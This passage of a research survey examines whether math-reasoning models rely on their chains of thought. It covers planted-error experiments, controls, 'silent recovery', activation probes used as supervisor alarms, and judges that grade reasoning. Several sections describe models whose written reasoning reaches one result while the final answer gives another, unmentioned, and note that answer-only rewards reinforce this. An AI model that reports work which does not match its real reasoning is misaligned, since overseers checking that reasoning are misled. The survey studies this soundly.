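Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much of the apparent importance of late steps comes from the line that states the answer. Models read finished GSM8K solutions, most of which ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and then gave their own answers. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 97% of the time when the solutions were intact. Corrupting the first or middle third of the steps had almost no effect, but corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 4 points.

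Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The answer line had far more influence than the reasoning. The same could happen in the running example if someone changed only step 6, to "The answer is x = −1". The derivation would be intact, but a model that copied the last line would answer −1. A researcher who looked only at the fall in accuracy might then conclude that step 6 is the most important reasoning step, although the earlier steps contain all the reasoning.

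The most sensitive position depended on the format of the solutions. Garcia also used 60 artificial problems whose early steps extract the necessary quantities and whose last steps do not restate the answer. Corrupting the first third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the final third lowered it only to 70%.

These experiments corrupted whole thirds of finished solutions, so they do not directly refute Zhang and colleagues, who altered single steps and let the model continue. But the objection is strongest against their largest figure, which comes from altering the last of four steps, where the altered number is often the answer itself and the model has little left to write. This does not explain the rise between steps 2 and 3. A simpler explanation than commitment is that the model has fewer steps left to notice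 the error.

The answer line affects some larger models much less. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer in all 200 cases, but Qwen 2.5-32B did so in only 1 of 100. With the answer line removed, the 32B model solved every problem, and corrupting any third of the reasoning lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Findings from a small model about where an error matters most may therefore not hold for a large one.

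### Controls

The most important control is to test the model on the question alone. If it does nearly as well without the chain as with it, its resistance to planted errors is weak evidence about whether it uses the chain. In Garcia's experiment, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 6% of the GSM8K problems from the question alone and 97% with the intact solution, so it clearly benefited from the solution. In Lanham and colleagues' tests on ARC Easy, written reasoning added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, so its answers could be expected to stay stable when the reasoning contained an error.

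The question-only test should let the model write as much as the main experiment does. An immediate answer is a fair comparison when the model reads a finished chain and must answer at once. When the model regenerates the rest of the chain, it can abandon the corrupted step and solve the problem again, so the question-only test should let it write a full solution. Gemma's ordinary accuracy on GSM8K was 86.5%, so it would have got most answers right even if it had ignored the altered steps and started over each time.

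The researcher should also find every place where the chain states the answer, then run the experiment with and without those statements. The replacement text should be tested separately because its wording can affect the answers. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence that ended "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers even when the reasoning was intact. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original format, so many of the model's correct answers had depended on the answer line.

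The experiment should plant errors at the beginning, middle and end of the chain, because testing only one position cannot show whether errors there have a different effect from errors elsewhere. It should also compare runs that continue from the corrupted step with runs that continue from the intact step and from a harmless rewording of it. If 10% of answers become wrong after a rewording and 25% after a planted error, only about 15 percentage points are plausibly due to the error.

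### Does an unchanged answer show that the model ignored its reasoning?

Researchers sometimes argue that if a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not use its written reasoning. The argument needs four premises:

1. Following the altered step would have changed the answer.
2. The model did not correct the error in writing.
3. Nothing else in the chain could have given the model the answer.
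4. The model uses an intact chain in the same way as a corrupted one.

A researcher can check whether following the altered step would have changed the answer, as Yee and colleagues did by hand. Without that check, the researcher may not notice that the supposedly wrong step is true, or that a wrong result still leads to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The model can also give the same answer but become less sure of it. A count of wrong answers does not capture this change, but the confidence measure that Ye and colleagues use can detect it.

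Written corrections are also easy to find by reading the continuation. A model that writes "wait, the sign should be minus" has read the altered step and responded to it. Its answer is unchanged because it used the reasoning, so it is wrong to treat an unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignored its reasoning in exactly the cases where the model checks its work most carefully.

Ruling out other sources for the answer is much harder. In the running example, a model that receives a corrupted step 2 can still solve the problem from the correct step 1, using one part of the chain and ignoring another. Qwen 2.5-3B did something similar when it gave correct answers after wrong reasoning and a correct answer line. It ignored the corrupted steps but still used the chain, since without the chain it was right only 6% of the time.

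The weakest of the four assumptions is that a model treats intact and corrupted chains alike. A model may rely on its reasoning when the steps fit together and return to the question when they do not. If a planted error doesn't change the final answer, the model may still have relied on the chain had it been intact.

Garcia's results also show that how much the model relies on the steps depends on whether it is reading a solution or writing one. When Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions and had to stop after one step, it gave the right answer 2% of the time, compared with 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% with the complete solution. The model needed the steps to arrive at an answer, but it could disregard corrupted steps when reading a finished solution whose last line was correct.

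An unchanged answer therefore supports only the conclusion that the model could reach the answer in that setting without that step being correct. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own tests, since they had no independent way to observe how the model actually reached its answers.

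## Wrong steps that leave the final answer correct

A planted error is *contained* if the final answer is still correct. This can happen in several ways, which can't be told apart from the answer alone. The table gives an example of each from the running problem, √(2x+3) = x.

| What contains the error | Example |
|---|---|
| A later check removes its effect | Step 3 reads (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0, which gives the candidates 3 and 1. Step 5 rejects 1, because √5 is not 1. |
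| The answer does not depend on it | Step 4 omits the case x = −1, which was no solution anyway. |
| A second error cancels it | Step 2 reads x² − 2x + 3 = 0. The solver then calculates the discriminant as 4 + 12 = 16 instead of 4 − 12 = −8, and gets 3 and −1 after all. |
| The model corrects it in writing | After the same step 2, the model writes that the 3 should have a minus sign, and continues from the right equation. |
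| The model recovers silently | The reasoning concludes from the same step 2 that there is no real solution, but the final answer is x = 3. |

In the first example, the argument is unsound even though step 5 correctly shows that 3 is a solution and 1 is not. The claim that there are no other solutions depends on the false factorisation. The answer is complete only because the error did not change the factor (x − 3).

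*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of natural errors that left the final answer correct. In one, a model needed the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but both have the integer part 3. In the other, a model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers of 24, and it built the tower with 4 levels instead of 24. Both towers end in 6, because 24 raised to any positive even power ends in 6.

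A cancelling error can be hard to distinguish from a silent recovery. If a model writes (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0 straight after the wrong step 2, it may have made a second error in factoring that happened to cancel the first, or it may have gone back to the correct equation in step 1. Repeated runs help distinguish the two, because a second error must produce exactly the right value to cancel the first. If most runs return to the correct factors, chance is an unlikely explanation.

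If the model retracts a wrong step and corrects it in writing, the remaining steps can form a complete and valid argument. The rule in *Right Is Not Enough* would still fail the chain because it multiplies the correctness of all the steps. It seems fairer to grade only the steps that the model has not retracted.

### Proofs have no final answer to compare

A proof problem states the theorem in advance, so the last line is correct whatever comes before it. A reader has to examine the argument to decide whether an error is contained.

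One way to tell whether a false step affects the conclusion is to trace which later steps rely on it. If the conclusion doesn't depend on the false step, even indirectly, deleting the step leaves the proof intact. If it does, the reader can correct the step and check whether the later steps still hold.

In the odd case of the proof that n² + n is even, n = 2k + 1 and the expression is (2k + 1)(2k + 2). A proof might wrongly rewrite this as 2(2k + 1)(k + 2) instead of 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). The conclusion needs only the factor of 2, which is still there after the correction. Another proof might claim that n² and n are both even for every n, so their sum is even. Correcting this claim leaves odd n without an argument, and the writer has to add that the sum of two odd numbers is also even.

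*AdvancedMathBench* makes a similar distinction between recoverable and fatal errors. Even a recoverable error makes the proof incorrect as written, so "contained" has a weaker meaning for a proof than for a numerical answer. It means that a small correction would repair the proof.

### Correct answers after uncorrected reasoning

Reasoning models first work on a problem at length, in a part called the *thinking*, and then write a final answer for the user, which often includes a short worked solution. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the thinking and found that many models gave the correct final answer without correcting the error there.

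In one experiment, GPT-5 was instructed to write the opening lines of a solution to each problem, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible point, and stop immediately. These lines were placed at the start of a model's thinking, and the model continued from there. A small grading model then checked the result at the end of the thinking and the one in the final answer against the correct answer.

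In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The error planted in the reasoning was 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model continued from there, subtracted 6 from 16, and ended its thinking with $20. In its final answer, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7, found that 9 eggs were left, and gave the correct result of $18 without mentioning the earlier result.

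That model was one of three "R1 models", with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on output from its reasoning model R1. On GSM8K, the R1 models recovered silently in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error in their thinking in under 6%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, they recovered silently in 41–59%.

The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, behaved differently. It corrected the error in its thinking in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH500 cases. It recovered silently in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases. For MATH500, the paper reports a silent recovery rate of 10.8% in the text but 5.8% in a table.

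The grader looked at where the thinking ended, not at each step, so a model that replaced the wrong value halfway through without comment would count as having corrected it. Many errors also propagated, and the 8-billion-parameter R1 model still gave a wrong final answer in at least 39% of the GSM8K cases.

#### Natural errors

Phan and colleagues also ran the models without planted errors. Wrong thinking followed by a correct answer made up 1.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions and less than 1% of solutions for every other model and dataset. They conclude that models rarely recover from their own errors.

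These percentages exaggerate the contrast with planted errors because they are shares of all solutions, most of which had correct thinking. The 8-billion-parameter model's thinking ended with a wrong result in 17.5% of the GSM8K problems. The model recovered in about 11% of those cases, or 1.9% of all problems. The other models recovered in 5–9% of such cases on GSM8K.

The gap is still large, but the two kinds of error also occur on different problems. A model makes natural errors mostly on problems that are hard for it, which it may get wrong again on a second attempt. Phan and colleagues planted errors in every problem, including many that the models could easily solve. A fairer comparison would plant errors only in problems that the model sometimes gets wrong by itself.

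### Did the models find the error or solve the problem again?

Phan and colleagues consider two other explanations for silent recovery. The models may have memorised the answers to public test problems, or they may have ignored their thinking and solved the problem from scratch. The table shows the share of silent recoveries on GSM8K in the original experiment and in four variations.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
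|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Newly written problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Final answer must begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5 created the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting of each GSM8K problem while keeping the structure of its solution. The models cannot have memorised the answers to these problems, yet they recovered about as often as on the originals, or more often. Silent recovery therefore does not require memorised answers.

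The test for ignored thinking is weaker because the thinking repeats the numbers in the hidden question. Hiding the question is meant to leave a model that ignores its thinking with nothing to work from. In the printed example, the thinking includes the 3 eggs for breakfast, the 4 for muffins, the 16 in total and the price of $2, and the final answer recalculates everything from those. The model must have used the thinking to get the numbers, but it could have done so without detecting the error in 3 + 4 = 6.

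Neither control rules out both memory of the answer and use of the question. Phan and colleagues hid the question only for the public problems, which a model might recognise from the thinking, and left it visible for the new problems. Hiding the question for new problems would rule out both in the same run.

Planting a wrong quantity instead of a wrong sum would also help. Suppose the question is hidden and, in the thinking, Janet bakes with 5 eggs and so uses 3 + 5 = 8. Nothing in the text would then lead to $18, so a model that gave that answer would almost certainly have memorized it.

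Re-solving seems the simplest explanation for most silent recoveries. Phan and colleagues also print the 32-billion-parameter model's response to the eggs problem without a planted error. Its final answer works through the whole calculation again, starting with the same sentence as the response with the error. This model apparently writes a second attempt anyway, so it need not have detected the error to add 3 and 4 correctly the second time.

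The thinking still affects the answer. When the final answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above," the 8-billion-parameter model's silent recoveries fell from 55.1% to 31.6%. The models seem to take quantities and a plan from the thinking, and sometimes to follow its results.

#### Evidence from inside the models

Phan and colleagues argue that the models do detect the error, and they look for evidence in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads and writes. For 1,000 questions, they compared the activations during two correct final answers, one after correct thinking and one after thinking with a planted error. They call the average difference the *critique vector*:

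v = (1/|Q|) Σ (h_planted(q) − h_correct(q)),

where Q is the set of questions and each h is the average activation over the words of the final answer.

They then added αv to the model's activations while it worked on other tasks. With α = 1, all four models became 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points better at locating errors in ProcessBench, and with α = −1 they became 1.5 to 4.2 points worse. The effect on planted GSM8K errors was much larger for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just over 50% with α = −1. The words most closely associated with the vector included "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" in the largest R1 model.

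These results are good evidence that the vector affects how critically a model reads, but weaker evidence that it represents silent recovery. The vector comes from comparing answers after wrong thinking with answers after right thinking, so it may represent only that the thinking was wrong.

Phan and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on the same comparison. When they applied it to cases in which the model had not recovered, it labelled 64–68% of them as recoveries. They consider this close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But a classifier that responded only to recovery should label almost none of these cases that way, so this one seems to respond largely to the wrong thinking.

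A second classifier, trained to separate recoveries from failures, did better, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K. (The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) However, both groups' activations came from the final answers, which contain a correct calculation in recoveries and an incorrect one in failures. The classifier may therefore have been detecting whether the answer was correct.

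### Internal signals that stated confidence misses

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) avoided this problem by reading the activations before the model wrote its answer. They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each. To corrupt a problem, they replaced the answer to one earlier step with a wrong value and recalculated the steps that depended on it. The wrong value could be off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, the result of a wrong operation, or based on the wrong percentage (such as 70% instead of 30%).

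They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell corrupted problems from clean ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.985 for every model they tested. When they trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC was still above 0.91, so it was not relying only on features specific to each kind of error.

The models' wording and confidence scores gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. The four versions without extended reasoning wrote 258 answers each and never expressed doubt. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Goel and colleagues report that answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often, but they give no error rates for the two groups.

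A supervisor might therefore be able to use an internal signal to detect an error that the model never mentions. But when Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance.

That result is less informative than it looks, because the models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and, without extended reasoning, solved only 23–31% of the clean problems. Goel and colleagues counted an error as harmful if the model answered the clean version correctly and the corrupted version wrongly. The remaining cases mix contained errors with the many problems that the model got wrong even in the clean version. A probe could distinguish contained from propagated errors fairly well and still do badly on this mixture.

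Goel and colleagues also used the probe as an alarm. In one variation, each alarm made the model redo the previous step and replace the wrong value. The probe then flagged 32–39% of the corrupted problems, down from 96–100%, but the final answers did not become more accurate. Redoing a step broke correct solutions almost as often as it fixed wrong ones. With models this weak, the replacement value may often have been wrong too.

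The timing of the measurement probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Phan and colleagues could separate recoveries from failures after the model had written its answer, whereas Goel and colleagues tried to predict the outcome beforehand, as a supervisor would need to.

### What a check of the final answer rewards

A program that checks only the final answer accepts every example in the table at the start of this section. If a model's training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the chain with (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0 gets the same reward as the original, so the reward does not discourage the slip as long as a later check catches it.

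When a model notices a wrong sign and corrects it in writing, rewarding its correct final answer probably reinforces a useful habit. But a model gets the same reward if it recovers without mentioning the error, as when its reasoning ends in $20 but it answers $18. Anyone who relies on that reasoning to check the answer will be misled.

The same problem affects step labels derived from final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's, which give a false step a high score if the solver usually still reaches the correct answer. With the 14-billion-parameter R1 model as the solver, the arithmetic errors that Phan and colleagues inserted would score at least 0.77 on average on GSM8K. A process reward model trained on such scores would learn to give high scores to steps like 3 + 4 = 6.

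Developers also use final answers to choose which model-written solutions to train on. Wang and colleagues warn that this lets flawed reasoning into the training data, so a model may learn the answers without learning how to get them. They expect this to limit how far models can improve by training on their own solutions, but did not train a model to test this.

### How often correct answers rest on bad reasoning

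Planted errors show that a solution with wrong steps can still end in the correct answer. To find out how often this happens naturally, people have to read the solutions.

For *Right Is Not Enough*, graduate students with competition experience judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Three annotators reviewed each judgement in turn. The table covers the 146 problems with a final answer and omits the dataset's 58 proof problems, which have none.

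| Source of problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 52 of 59 | 28 (53.8%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection used to train models | 52 of 56 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 117 of 146 | 58 (49.6%) |

Only about half of the correct answers had sound reasoning. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of *flawed* solutions for OpenMathReasoning, but the counts fit only if it is the share of sound ones.) None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Even if a fifth of such answers did, a sample that small would contain none about 5% of the time.

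Annotators classed 59.8% of these models' flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34.1% as guesses, for example when a model tried a few cases and spotted a pattern but never proved it. Most of the flawed solutions therefore contain an argument that never established the answer, so planting one wrong number in a correct chain would not reproduce them, even if a later step corrected the number.

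Wang and colleagues had people check solutions that models from 2024 wrote to problems ranging from high-school competitions to olympiads. They call a correct answer with flawed reasoning a *false positive*. False positives were more common on harder problems, and more common for Meta's general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen models trained for mathematics. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B, mainly because Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

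In one extreme case, Llama answered a competition problem about pairs of subsets with a seven-step plan. The plan called for deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating the ratio, but Llama did none of this. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

The rate of false positives depends heavily on how strict the annotators are. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to disregard minor errors that did not affect the final answer. Because the final answer is correct in every false positive, the annotators had to decide for themselves which errors were minor. The wrong decimal in the cube-root problem did not affect the answer but still appears among the examples of false positives.

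Generating more solutions did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 256 attempts per problem and found false positives at every sample size. The worst affected measure was *Pass@N*, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. A little arithmetic shows why. If an attempt has probability g of reaching the right answer by a bad route, at least one of N independent attempts will do so with probability

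1 − (1 − g)ᴺ.

Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the competitions in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 256 attempts per problem, even blind guessing (g = 0.001) would therefore hit the correct answer at least once on 23% of the problems, and models guess much better than that.

Both studies used models weaker than today's, so their rates may no longer hold. The rates also do not carry over to easy problems. When Uesato and colleagues compared two models on grade-school problems, at most about a fifth of the correct answers had a wrong step, so a correct answer was much better evidence of sound reasoning.

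### Can a judge catch what the answer check misses?

One remedy is to have a second model read the reasoning. The measure *CoT-Pass@k* counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its chain of thought. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judges detect errors.

They started with 720 correctly answered solutions by two Qwen3.5 models, to mathematical problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program produced five versions of each solution, 3,600 in all:

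- *Clean:* the original solution.
- *Wrong number:* one number in the middle of the chain is slightly off, but the rest of the chain and the answer are unchanged.
- *Missing ending:* the last quarter of the chain is gone, and the correct answer follows directly after the cut.
- *Wrong answer:* only the final answer is different.
- *Consistent wrong answer:* the final answer is wrong, and the same wrong value replaces the correct one throughout the chain.

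The second and third versions have a damaged chain but a correct answer, so a judge can reject them only by reading the reasoning. The last two versions test whether a judge penalizes a wrong answer, and whether the penalty is smaller when the chain agrees with that answer.

Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

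| Judge | Clean | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90% | 92% |

The wrong number made no detectable difference for any judge. Removing a quarter of the argument also made little difference, although it left a visible break. The two larger judges rejected many more chains only when the final answer was wrong, and they rejected fewer of those when the chain supported the wrong answer. The smallest judge, the one CoT-Pass@k specifies, accepted most of the wrong answers too.

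The wrong-number test may be somewhat harsh on the judges, who could have good reasons to accept some of the chains. The steps after the wrong number are left unchanged, so they still use the correct value, and a reader might dismiss the wrong one as a typo. The chains also come from reasoning models, which often try an approach and abandon it. If the program changed a number in an abandoned attempt, the solution would still be sound.

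Neither excuse applies as well to the chains with missing endings. Some of those chains may have reached the answer earlier and contained only a check in the last quarter, but probably not nearly all of them. Together, the five versions suggest that the two larger judges mainly check whether the final answer is right and whether the chain agrees with it.

The difference between Pass@k (the same measure as Pass@N) and CoT-Pass@k is meant to measure how much of a model's success rests on bad reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it averaged 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The judges evidently reject some chains by weaker models, so the drop may partly reflect better reasoning. But a judge that ignores the steps would also produce a small difference once most answers are correct. Suppose it rejects 7% of correct answers at random, and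 a model answers a problem correctly in 3 of its 64 attempts. The problem drops out of CoT-Pass@64 only if the judge rejects all three, which happens about once in 3,000 cases.
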